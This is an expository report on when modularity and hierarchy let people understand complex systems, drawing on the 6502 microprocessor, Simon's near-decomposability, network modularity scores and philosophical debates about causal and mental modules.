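# Modularity and hierarchy: when models of the parts let people understand a complex system

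## The hope of understanding a whole through its parts

A modular system has parts that people can describe, change or study largely apart from the rest, and a hierarchical system has parts within parts. Engineers rely on both properties to understand machines with thousands or billions of components. Many scientists hope the same properties will let them understand cells, brains and other systems that nobody designed. A convenient model case is the MOS 6502, an 8-bit microprocessor that went on sale in 1975 and ran home computers such as the Apple II and the Commodore PET.

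### The 6502, level by level

*The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), which explains one of the chip's circuits down to the silicon, gives the chip's total as 4,528 transistors. Of these, 3,510 work as switches, and the other 1,018 work as resistors that hold a wire at high voltage unless a switch connects it to ground. High voltage stands for 1 and ground for 0. A switch closes when its input, the voltage on its control terminal, is high. If two switches sit in a row between an output wire and ground, with one resistor holding the wire high, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. This circuit is a NAND gate. If the two switches are side by side instead, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the circuit is a NOR gate. Anyone who knows these two rules can work out a gate's output from its inputs without thinking about voltages.

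*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the levels above the gates. A few gates form a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and any carry from the digit to the right, and produces a sum digit and a new carry. Eight of these in a row add two bytes, and they belong to the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the chip that calculates. The unit works with registers, which store one byte each, and with an instruction decoder. The processor reads an instruction from memory, the decoder turns it into signals that switch on the right registers and the right operation, and the result goes to a register or back to memory. The processor then moves on to the next instruction. Repeating this cycle produces all of the chip's behaviour, including a game of Donkey Kong.

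A student who knows this much can predict what the chip will do with a sum that the student has never seen it perform. After an addition the 6502 updates four one-bit flags, called carry, zero, negative and overflow. Two of them show whether the sum fitted in a byte. The carry flag becomes 1 if the sum does not fit in a byte that stands for a number from 0 to 255. The overflow flag becomes 1 if the sum does not fit in a byte that stands for a number from −128 to 127. With the carry flag at 0 beforehand, three additions come out like this:

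| Addition | Result byte | Carry flag | The same addition with signed numbers | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 + 40 | 120 | 0 | 80 + 40 gives 120 | 0 |
| 80 + 80 | 160 | 0 | 80 + 80 gives −96 | 1 |
| 200 + 100 | 44 | 1 | −56 + 100 gives 44 | 0 |

The student can also explain the overflow flag. Call the top digits of the two numbers A7 and B7, and the carry into the top position C6. The circuit computes

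V = (not A7 and not B7 and C6) or (A7 and B7 and not C6).

The first bracket covers two positive numbers whose sum comes out negative, as with 80 + 80, and the second covers two negative numbers whose sum comes out positive. The formula also lets us predict the effect of a fault. If the wire that brings C6 to the overflow circuit breaks and stays at 0, while the adder still receives its carry, every sum will still be right. But the flag will miss every overflow of two positive numbers and report an overflow for every pair of negative ones, even −1 + −1. The student can work this out without tracing even ten of the 3,510 transistors.

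### The terms

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a complex system roughly as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole. This difficulty is practical, so a person may believe that the parts determine the whole in principle and still be, in Simon's phrase, "a pragmatic holist".

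A *module* is a part of a system that people can describe, change or study largely apart from the rest. Its *interface* is the limited set of quantities or signals through which it and other modules affect each other. The one-bit adder's interface is three input digits and two output digits. If an engineer built the adder from a different arrangement of gates, the rest of the chip would work as before, as long as the two outputs still depended on the three inputs in the same way and arrived in time. Modules on the actual chip are not completely separate, however. The overflow circuit needs only a few gates of its own because it uses a NAND signal and a NOR signal that the arithmetic unit already produces for other purposes.

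Simon used the word *hierarchy* for any arrangement of parts within parts, whether or not some parts have authority over others, such as organelles in cells and cells in tissues, or sentences in paragraphs and paragraphs in chapters. The *span* of a system is the number of subsystems into which it divides at one level. Simon borrowed the term from management, where a boss's span of control is the number of people who report to him. The byte-wide adder has a span of eight. A diamond has an enormous span because the crystal divides directly into its carbon atoms, with no levels in between. Simon called such a hierarchy flat.

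*Composition* means deriving a model of the whole from models of the parts and the way they connect. A complete table for the byte-wide adder would need 131,072 rows, one for each combination of its 17 input digits. The table for a one-bit adder needs eight. Someone who has the small table and knows that each adder's carry feeds the next adder can work out any row of the large table.

A *global model* accounts for the behaviour of the whole system and not only of its parts. The 6502 has at least two. James, Silverman and Silverman, in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, modelled each physical layer of the chip and turned the result into a network of wires and transistors that a computer can simulate. Programmers use a much smaller model, which includes only registers, memory and instructions, and which thousands of hobbyists learnt. Both models predict what a program will do, but nobody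 could hold the first in mind, since Jonas and Kording's simulation of that kind produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

### Where the hope comes from

Three writers did much to spread the idea that people might understand systems no engineer designed in the way engineers understand such a chip. Simon, a professor of administration who also worked on problem solving by computers, argued that complex systems are very often hierarchical. He thought that hierarchies evolve faster than other complex forms because their stable parts survive while the whole is still incomplete. He also thought that links within a subsystem are usually much stronger than links between subsystems, which he illustrated with heat spreading through a building. If so, an investigator can ignore most of the detail. Simon remarked that someone studying the dealings between two nations does not need to study how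 each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other. Hierarchies also tend to repeat a few kinds of part, which shortens their description. Simon demonstrated this with a square of 64 letters, which he rewrote in 35 symbols by naming its recurring blocks.

Simon saw a weakness in his own case, which was that people might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without a hierarchy. The world would then look hierarchical whether or not it was. He left the matter open, though he thought his evolutionary argument was at least half of the truth. The doubt remains serious, because a list of well-understood hierarchies cannot show how common non-hierarchical complex systems are.

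The vision researcher David Marr described levels of another sort, using a supermarket cash register as his example in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982). The first level explains what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition matches what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The second level explains how the machine adds, including how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The third level covers the physical device. Very different devices can carry out a procedure. A child with a pencil may use the same one as the cash register, and two inventors once built a machine that plays tic-tac-toe out of wooden Tinkertoys.

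Each lower level in Marr's scheme is a way of carrying out the level above, not a part of it. Carrying digits, for example, is one procedure for doing addition, whereas a gate is a part of an adder. The 6502 has both kinds of level, and accounts of it often fail to distinguish them. Marr's levels are also less independent than he first supposed. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, counted four of them and called them "nearly independent". Marr (1982), in *Vision*, answered "Not really" to the question of whether they really are independent, since the choice of procedure depends on both the task and the hardware.

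In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Lazebnik (2002) criticised how his field works by imagining his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many identical radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. They single out as important any wire whose removal silences the music. Eventually they have a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. The catalogue may be enough to repair a radio with one burnt-out component, but probably not one with several adjustable components out of tune, because neither a component's appearance nor its connections show how it is tuned.

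An engineer would have a circuit diagram. It follows fixed conventions, so every engineer reads it the same way, and it gives the quantities that matter, such as the capacity of each capacitor. It also lets engineers recognise familiar modules, such as amplifiers, in a device they have never seen. Lazebnik concluded that biology lacked such a language and that cells might look less complex once it had one. His argument is a satirical thought experiment, so it offers no evidence that cells contain anything like amplifiers. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied that biologists can edit a genome to good effect without deeply understanding the organism. That is true of many repairs, but it concerns only control, while Lazebnik's complaint was also about prediction and understanding.

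### The hope as an argument

None of the three put the hope in the form of an argument. It needs four premises:

1. The system divides into parts whose links to one another are weak or simple.
2. Investigators can find that division.
3. Models of the parts, joined through their interfaces, predict the whole at each level.
4. The description at each level fits in a human mind, and moving between levels amounts to understanding the whole.

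If all four hold, people can understand the whole through models of its parts.

The words "or simple" in the first premise matter. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2018) attributes to brain scientists the stricter assumption that interactions between components are negligible and that any capacity of the whole is the sum of the capacities of the parts. He rejects this assumption for brains, and the 6502 does not meet it either. When the chip adds 1 to 255, the carry from the rightmost adder runs through the other seven and changes each of their sum digits. This strong link doesn't make the chip hard to understand, because the carry is a single digit that follows a known rule. Even the milder premise is an open question for the brain, since nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise it, as Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer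 the brain like a computer?*

Each premise depends on the one before it, so the conclusion fails if any of them is false. If the system does not divide into parts, investigators have none to find, and unless they find the right parts, they have nothing suitable to model. If the models cannot be combined, investigators learn only about the parts. And when only a computer can follow the resulting prediction, people have a working model but do not understand the system.

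A system can also satisfy some premises and fail others. The 6502 certainly divides into modules, but when Jonas and Kording studied it as if it were a brain, the standard methods of neuroscience did not recover its hierarchy. Marr had expected this result for anyone who records from single elements of a computer. Engineers avoid the problem because they have the plans. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, likewise points out that a radio comes with an instruction manual and a cell does not. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, in part because he no longer had its diagram. His imaginary biologists get further but still fail at the third premise. They know the components and the connections, but a model that omits the tuning cannot predict whether the radio will play.

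The fourth premise can fail when the other three hold. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, writes that an engineer who has traced out the components and drawn the circuit diagram has understood the radio. That is plausible for a hundred components. A computer could use a diagram of the 6502's 3,510 transistors, with no larger units marked on it, to predict everything the chip does, but most readers of the diagram would understand the chip no better than before. Size is a smaller obstacle than it seems, as long as the span stays moderate and there are few kinds of parts. With a span of ten parts to each part, four levels are enough for 10,000 components and ten levels for ten billion, more than the 2.5 billion transistors in the Xeon processor that *The 6502 microprocessor chip* describes as almost hopeless to understand. A system of 3,510 different parts,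 all on one level, would be much harder to understand than either the 6502 or the Xeon.

The conclusion applies only to understanding a whole through its parts. Physicists understand the pressure and temperature of a gas in a bottle without an equation for each molecule. Marr used this case to argue that people can almost never understand a complex system by simply extrapolating from its elementary components. They need to describe the higher level in its own terms and then show that this description agrees with that of the components. People may still be able to understand a system in this way if it fails one of the four premises.

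## Four things people mean by a module

So far, this report has used "module" to mean a part that people can describe, change or study largely apart from the rest. A part may allow one of these but not another. An anatomist can describe the heart without mentioning the liver, but if the heart stops, the liver soon fails too. Researchers who needed a more exact term have adopted narrower definitions, and four of them bear on whether people can understand a whole through its parts.

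| Sense | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A cluster of elements with many links among themselves and few to the rest | Count the links inside the cluster and compare the number with what chance would produce |
| Functional | A part that does one job for the whole | Name the job, then check that this part does it, that no other part does, and that the part does nothing else |
| Causal | A mechanism that people can change while the other mechanisms stay as they are | Change it and check whether the others still follow the same rules |
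| Encapsulated | A process that cannot draw on information held elsewhere | Keep its input the same, change the information elsewhere and see whether its output changes |

People can easily slide from one sense to another. *Modularity*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, defines modularity as the extent to which a system divides into clusters. It then suggests that the more modular a system is, the better chance people have of understanding its "cognition". That would follow only if each cluster also had a job, which a cluster need not have.

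### Structural modules

To look for structural modules, investigators draw the system as a network, with nodes for its elements and links for the connections between them. They then search for the division into clusters that has the highest score. The usual score, Q, comes from Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, and researchers now apply it to brains and artificial neural networks as well as to social groups. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why it is not enough to look for few links between clusters. If all the nodes go into one cluster, there are no links between clusters at all, and nobody has learnt anything. A good division has fewer links between its clusters than chance would produce, and therefore more inside them. The formula is

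Q = sum over all clusters of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ].

L is the number of links in the whole network, and l is the number inside the cluster. d is the number of link ends attached to the cluster's nodes, so a link inside the cluster adds two to d and a link that leaves it adds one. The first term is the share of all links that are inside the cluster. The second is the share expected there if every node kept its number of links but the links joined nodes at random. Each end of a link would then land in the cluster with probability d/2L, and both ends with probability (d/2L)².

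Take two triangles joined by a single link. The network has 7 links, of which each triangle contains 3. Each triangle also has 7 of the 14 link ends, so the chance term is (7/14)², or 1/4. The score is

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

If we move one of the two joining nodes into the other triangle's cluster, the score falls to about 0.12. If we treat the whole network as one cluster, the score is exactly 0. The division into two triangles, which most people would choose from a drawing, scores highest.

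In large networks, the highest-scoring division can miss clusters that are just as obvious. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, considered a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. All the nodes in a group link to one another, and a single link joins each group to the next. The natural division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores 0.888, so a program that maximizes the score will not return the natural division.

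The reason is the chance term. Each group has 22 link ends and the ring has 330 links, so chance would put 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73, links between two neighbouring groups. The actual number is 1, which is more than chance predicts, so merging the two groups raises the score. In a ring of only ten such groups, chance would put 2.2 links between neighbours, and the groups would stay separate. Whether a group counts as a module therefore depends on the size of the rest of the network. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that, in general, two clusters joined to each other and to the rest of the network by single links can go undetected if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the network.

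This matters in practice because real networks usually contain clusters of very different sizes, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) points out. Some researchers have added an adjustable setting that makes the score favour smaller or larger clusters. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that the score still merges small clusters at low settings and splits large ones at high settings, and that in some test networks no setting recovers clusters that other methods find easily. According to *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023), Traag and colleagues proved that another criterion, the Constant Potts Model, is free of the resolution limit as they define it, though their definition does not cover the whole of the original problem.

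The score can also be high when a network has no modules. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied networks in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2 per cent, a typical division into seven equal clusters has about 8 links inside each cluster. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that at least one division usually has about 36 inside each. That division puts some 250 of the network's roughly 400 links inside clusters and scores about 0.5. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention that a score above 0.3 to 0.4 usually counts as a clear sign of modules, and the two triangles only just reach that level. A score therefore means little without a comparison with the scores of random networks, which Guimerà and colleagues recommend.

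### Functional modules

A functional module does one job, meaning one thing that a part contributes to what the whole system does. The one-bit adder in the 6502 is a clear case. The test is harder to apply to organisms, because whether a part does one job depends on how we describe what it does. The heart has one job if we describe it as pumping blood, but two if we count delivering oxygen and spreading heat separately.

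Some jobs also have no compact part that does them. Some biologists have used the number of part types in an organism as a stand-in for the number of functions it has. McShea (2000), in *Functional complexity in organisms: Parts as proxies*, objects that nobody has demonstrated that the two numbers are connected, and that many functions may be spread widely through the body, as the fight-or-flight response seems to be. The adrenal glands, heart, lungs and gut all change their activity within moments of a fright, and all of them do other work the rest of the time.

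### Causal modules, and Cartwright's toaster

The causal sense comes from philosophers who study how scientists infer causes. Falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms. If someone holds the needle still, the storm comes anyway. The mechanism linking pressure to the needle and the one linking pressure to the storm are therefore separate modules.

In *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, Woodward makes this precise for a system described by equations, each with an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The set of equations is modular if it meets two conditions. Each equation must continue to hold when someone changes the causes on its right-hand side, at least within some range. It must also be possible to set the effect in any one equation from outside so that only that equation stops holding.

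An example with invented numbers shows why the second condition matters. Suppose X affects Z both directly and through Y. One model has the equations Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, and another has Y = 2X and Z = 7X. The models make identical predictions as long as nobody interferes (when X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 7), so observing the undisturbed system can't distinguish them. But if someone holds Y at 0 and leaves X at 1, the first model predicts that Z will be 1, while the second still predicts 7. If Z turns out to be 1, the second model is not modular, because its equation for Z stopped holding when only Y was changed. Hausman and Woodward argued that a set of equations that is not modular does not represent the causes fully and correctly.

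Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, disagreed. She used a toaster to attack a closely related claim, that every effect in a system has a cause of its own that affects nothing else. When the toast is done, a sensor that has expanded in the heat completes a circuit, and an electromagnet pulls a catch that releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it has to move exactly as the lever does, and no separate cause can move the rack alone. Cartwright also imagined a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a cover that nobody can open without disturbing every step at once. The view she opposed implies that either nobody could build such a device or its steps would not be causes of one another, and she found both conclusions strange.

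Woodward replies to the toaster example that the rack can be unbolted from the lever. Cartwright had anticipated this and argued that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of that design, rather than a cause within it, and that without a design there is no definite question about levers and racks. Woodward thinks this objection is irrelevant because modularity requires only that someone who removes the bolts can move the rack without the lever, whether or not the result is still a toaster. He adds that engineers can generalise because parts such as electromagnets behave in much the same way in many different machines.

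The sealed device is harder for Woodward. He replies that a change need not be practicable, as long as it makes sense to ask what would happen if it were made. Nobody can double the distance between the earth and the moon and leave everything else alone, but Newton's theory can be used to calculate the effect on the tides. He also concedes that modularity may have exceptions, and suggests that people treat it as a reliable default, much as the visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) admitted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument for a related principle about causes and probabilities, and restated the argument.

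The toaster example reflects a disagreement about what a causal model is for. In a passage from *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* that Woodward quotes, Cartwright (2002) wrote that equations are meant to state the causes at work in a system, not what would happen if one of the equations failed. Woodward replies that scientists often learn how a complex system works by disturbing some parts and leaving others intact. This method would be hard to explain if facts about a part implied nothing about its behaviour under such disturbances.

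Woodward seems to have the stronger argument about the toaster example when the question is what "cause" means. His defence is less useful to someone who wants to understand an actual system, because a change that is only conceptually possible provides no information without a good theory. Cartwright's paper suggests a partial remedy. Doctors cannot easily give patients a drug without also raising their hopes, so they give a control group a dummy treatment that raises hopes equally and compare the two groups. Investigators can thus study a cause they cannot change on its own, provided they can measure or balance its other effects.

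### Encapsulated modules

In psychology, the word usually goes back to Jerry Fodor's 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists his nine features of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow range of subjects. A mental system counts as modular if it has most of the nine to an interesting degree, but informational encapsulation is the most important. A system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing an input, it can use only that input and the information it stores.

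The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads and the other has reversed arrowheads. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, because the process that judges length cannot use what they know.

Other cases show that the test depends on where we draw the system's boundary. When a cough replaces the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recording, listeners hear the missing sound anyway. The philosopher Jesse Prinz took this as evidence that general beliefs influence hearing. But the listeners may only be using a store of English words within the language system, in which case that system is still encapsulated. People who hear "ba" while they watch a face say "ga" often report hearing "da". Hearing is therefore not sealed off from sight, but a single system that handles speech from both ears and eyes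 could still be sealed off from everything else.

Fodor thought that only perception and language are modular in this sense. When people decide what to believe, anything they know may be relevant, so the process cannot be encapsulated. Later theorists such as Peter Carruthers hold that thought is modular too, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they use "module" in a somewhat different sense. If Fodor is right, encapsulated modules could help us understand how we see and how we parse sentences, but not how we reason.

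### How the senses come apart

For every pair of senses there are parts that qualify under one and fail the other.

| Example | A module in this sense | Not a module in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| A dense cluster in a random network | Structural | Functional: the links fell there by chance and the cluster has no job |
| The link from air pressure to a barometer | Causal | Structural: no division of pressure, needle and storm scores above 0 |
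| The 6502 in a home computer, joined to the memory by a few dozen wires | Structural | Encapsulated: it can fetch any byte in the memory |
| A group of brain cells that serves two tasks | Causal: people can disable the group on its own | Functional: it has two jobs |
| Deciding what to believe, on Fodor's account | Functional | Encapsulated: any knowledge may be relevant |
| A supermarket till that fetches prices from a central computer | Causal: a technician can replace it and leave the computer alone | Encapsulated: the bill depends on prices stored elsewhere |

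The brain cells in the table are based on an example of Woodward's. Some neurons are active both when an animal grasps a peanut and when it watches another animal do so. If each task also uses neurons of its own, investigators can disrupt one task without disrupting the other. If both tasks used exactly the same neurons, Woodward would speak of one mechanism with two functions, or look for a more abstract description under which the two tasks are one. The more abstract description shows how easily redescribing a task moves a functional boundary.

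### One organism, several divisions

Even people who agree on what a module is may divide the same organism differently. Anatomists, physiologists and developmental biologists, for example, may draw the boundaries between its parts in different places. The philosopher William Wimsatt analysed this problem in the early 1970s in work that includes *Complexity and Organization*, which starts from Simon's remark about pragmatic holists. Wimsatt called a system descriptively complex when the divisions do not match, and interactionally complex when causes and effects also cross from one division into another.

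To an anatomist, for example, the pancreas is one organ. A physiologist assigns it to two systems, because most of its cells make digestive juices for the gut while a small minority release insulin and other hormones into the blood. The system that controls blood sugar includes the hormone-releasing cells as well as the liver, muscles and body fat. A surgeon who removes the pancreas therefore damages both systems. An embryologist divides the pancreas according to the two buds of the early gut from which it grows, but this division doesn't match the physiologist's, because both buds produce both kinds of tissue.

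In a later paper, Wimsatt connected his analysis with a remark by the ecologist Richard Levins that when subsystems have evolved together, it may be hard even to decide what the relevant subsystems are. Organisms may still have modules, because each way of dividing them may suit its own purpose, but models based on different divisions are harder to combine. A model of the pancreas and a model of blood-sugar control overlap rather than meeting at an interface, so an investigator cannot simply connect the outputs of one to the inputs of the other, as one could with two adders.

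### Which sense the hope needs

A high Q is only indirect support for the premise that links between parts are weak or simple, because Q, in the form given above, counts links and ignores their strength and the rule they follow. A causal module gives more direct support, because the rest of the system can change without altering the rule that the module follows. In a system that processes information, encapsulation also supports the premise, since it limits what can enter a part.

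Investigators looking for a system's parts have good reason to start with structural clusters, because they can compute them from a wiring diagram without any experiment. They then have to show that the clusters match modules of another kind. Newman writes only that tightly knit groups in a metabolic network "could provide evidence" that different groups perform different functions.

The causal sense of "module" matters most for predicting the whole from models of its parts. A model of a part built under one set of conditions must still hold when the neighbouring parts behave differently, and the test for causal modules checks this. The part need not be fully encapsulated. For example, a model of the supermarket till works well if it treats prices as an input. But if a part can draw on anything stored anywhere in the system, as Fodor believed reasoning can, its model can't be connected to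 the others through a small interface.

A description needs functional modules to be simple enough for a person to keep in mind. Someone who knows that a circuit adds numbers can ignore its gates. A part that follows a reliable rule but has no job anyone can name may be just as useful in a computer simulation, but it is harder for a person to remember.

Understanding a complex system through models of its parts therefore requires a single division into parts that are both causal and functional modules, with boundaries investigators can detect. Engineers can aim for this from the start, as software designers do when they hide each part's inner workings from the rest of the program. Nobody arranged for the boundaries to coincide in organisms, so biologists have to establish case by case whether they do.

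## Near-decomposability: strong links within parts, weak links between them

Few parts of natural systems are completely separate from their surroundings, so anyone modeling them one at a time needs to know how much influence between them they can safely ignore. Simon addressed this problem with the concept of *near-decomposability*. A system is decomposable if its subsystems do not affect one another, which is roughly true of the molecules in a thin gas. It is nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak compared with the links inside them, but not negligible.

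### Rooms and cubicles

Simon explained the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

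The example illustrates two general propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. For the building, the aggregate is the average temperature of a room. Once the cubicles in each room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest of the process.

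Four cubicles are enough to show both effects. Suppose A1 and A2 make up one room and B1 and B2 another, and the four stand in a row in that order. Heat passes between the two cubicles of a room at a rate of 1 per hour, so a cubicle that is 10 degrees cooler than its neighbour starts to warm by 10 degrees an hour. Through the wall between A2 and B1, heat passes at a rate of w. If each name stands for a temperature, the temperatures change at these rates:

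- A1 changes at A2 − A1
- A2 changes at (A1 − A2) + w(B1 − A2)
- B1 changes at (B2 − B1) + w(A2 − B1)
- B2 changes at B1 − B2

Any set of starting temperatures is a sum of four patterns, each of which keeps its shape as it shrinks. One is the average temperature of the building, which never changes. Two others shrink at rates of at least 2 per hour. The slowest pattern to disappear is the one in which one room is warmer than the other, and the rooms mirror each other: B1 is as far below the average as A2 is above it. Let x be A1's departure from the average and y be A2's. Then x changes at y − x, and y changes at x − y − 2wy. Both can shrink at the same rate λ only if y = (1 − λ)x and λ² − 2(1 + w)λ + 2w = 0. The smaller solution is

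λ = 1 + w − √(1 + w²).

If w is 0.01, λ is also about 0.01. The difference between the rooms then takes about 100 hours to fall to 37 per cent of its original size, while a difference between the cubicles of one room takes half an hour. A2's departure from the average is 99 per cent of A1's, so one thermometer, in either cubicle, is enough for the room. If w is 1, the wall insulates no better than the partitions. λ is then about 0.59 and A2's departure is only 41 per cent of A1's, so a single thermometer per room is misleading. The table shows the temperatures over time if A1 starts at 30 degrees, B1 at 10 and the other two at 20.

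| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| After 2 hours, w = 0.01 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| After 100 hours, w = 0.01 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| After 2 hours, w = 1 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 18.2 |

We can check the short-run proposition by starting both cubicles of room B 10 degrees warmer. After two hours, room A is only about 0.1 degrees warmer than in the table if w is 0.01, but about 3.7 degrees warmer if w is 1.

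The long-run proposition can also be checked with a model that has just one temperature per room. In that model, the difference between the rooms shrinks at the rate w. When w is 0.01, the true rate is 0.00995, so the model's rate is half a per cent too high. When w is 1, it is about 70 per cent too high.

### The theorem and the size of the error

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, proved a general result of this kind. They described a system by a matrix, a table that gives the strength of the link between each element and every other. For the four cubicles, leaving out each cubicle's link with itself, it looks like this:

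| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | | w | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | w | | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The strong links lie in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, one block for each room. Simon wrote ε for the upper limit on the entries outside the blocks. According to the theorem, as ε approaches zero, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. The independent subsystems describe short-run behavior, and the aggregate system describes long-run behavior.

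The result also applies to random processes. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) treats this case, in which each entry in the matrix is the probability of moving from one state to another. For example, a visitor might wander at random among the cubicles of a room and rarely go through the door to the next room. After a few moves, the chance of finding the visitor in a particular cubicle still depends on which room the visitor started in, but hardly at all on which cubicle.

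The original theorem assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and add up, as they do for heat, and that the strengths of the links don't change. It guarantees a good approximation if the links between parts are weak enough, but someone with an actual system needs to know how weak they must be.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, addressed this question for chance processes. He related the accuracy of the approximation to the maximum degree of coupling between subsystems, which he also called ε, how firmly each subsystem holds together internally, and each subsystem's conditioning. Conditioning measures how much small changes in the numbers that describe a subsystem can alter its behaviour. For small ε, the error is at most proportional to ε, a result that *Near complete decomposability* (1997) takes as its starting point.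 The four cubicles follow the same rule. A2's departure from the average falls short of A1's by about 1 per cent when w is 0.01, and by about half as much when w is 0.005.

Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates that account for ε². For the cubicles, the corresponding correction replaces the rate w with w − w²/2. When w is 0.01, this gives 0.00995, which is practically exact. When w is 1, meaning the walls are no better than the partitions, even the corrected model is poor, giving 0.5 when the correct value is 0.59.

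Each subsystem must also be tightly connected inside, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the partitions insulate as well as the wall, so that heat passes everywhere at a rate of 0.01. The links between the rooms are as weak as in the first example, yet A2's departure is only 41 per cent of A1's, just as it is when every rate is 1, though everything takes 100 times as long. A biologist who finds that two groups of cells barely affect each other therefore still needs to show that each group is tightly connected inside. Otherwise, a single number will not describe the group.

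### The "empty world"

Simon gave a physical reason why strong links should stay inside small parts. An atom can form only a limited number of strong bonds. Once the hydrogen and oxygen in a water molecule have used theirs, only weaker forces are left to connect the molecule with others. The covalent bonds within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, whereas a hydrogen bond between molecules has about 10. Similarly, electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel out within small pieces of matter, so gravity matters more between planets.

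People have limits too, since a person can carry on only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with large numbers of others. But Simon recognised that these limits are not universal. A broadcast can reach an audience of any size, and nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific links over great distances. An investigator therefore cannot assume that two distant parts of a brain are weakly linked.

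Simon generalised from such cases to the "empty world hypothesis". Most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. For example, Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, notes that Newton's account of the planets had to include only about ten of the solar system's 100,000 or so objects. This cuts the number of pairs from about five billion to 45. Ryan also points out that the force between two bodies does not depend on any third body, so Newton could consider each pair separately and add the forces. If the effect of one link depends on what is happening in the others, a system may be hard to understand even when few of its parts are strongly connected.

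It is also not obvious how to measure the strength of a link. Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, distinguish three things people may mean by an intense interaction: one part has a large effect on another, the effect arrives quickly, or many of the elements interact. These do not always occur together, and a large effect does not require frequent contact. A finance department may contact a workshop only once a year but halve its budget in that one message. Simon observed that employees generally interact more with colleagues in their own department than with people in others. This is good evidence about the frequency of contact, but the theorem requires the effects between departments to be small.

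### Hubs and accumulated weak links

Simon himself named one exception. Economists use input–output tables to record how much each industry buys from the others. Simon thought these tables showed that the economy is nearly decomposable, except that consumption is strongly linked to most of the other subsystems. He wrote that this required only a slight change to the theory, but he did not say what the change was.

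Suppose a ventilation shaft in the building exchanges heat quickly with every room. The rooms are no longer independent even in the short run, because a hot room soon warms the shaft, and the shaft warms the other rooms. But each room still depends on the others only through the shaft's temperature, so an investigator who measures that temperature can go on modelling each room separately. The link is strong but simple, like the carry between adders in the 6502. The same approach works for consumption only if a few quantities, such as total spending, are enough to describe how households affect industries. If every household reacts differently to every price, describing that link may be almost as complicated as describing the whole economy.

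Some organisations do not fit inside any one part of a system. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of labour unions and corporate lobby groups, which matter a great deal in a democracy but are not contained within the state. A lobby group may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare system's business strategy. The parts overlap, as with the pancreas and the system that controls blood sugar, and weakening the links between them would not remove the overlap.

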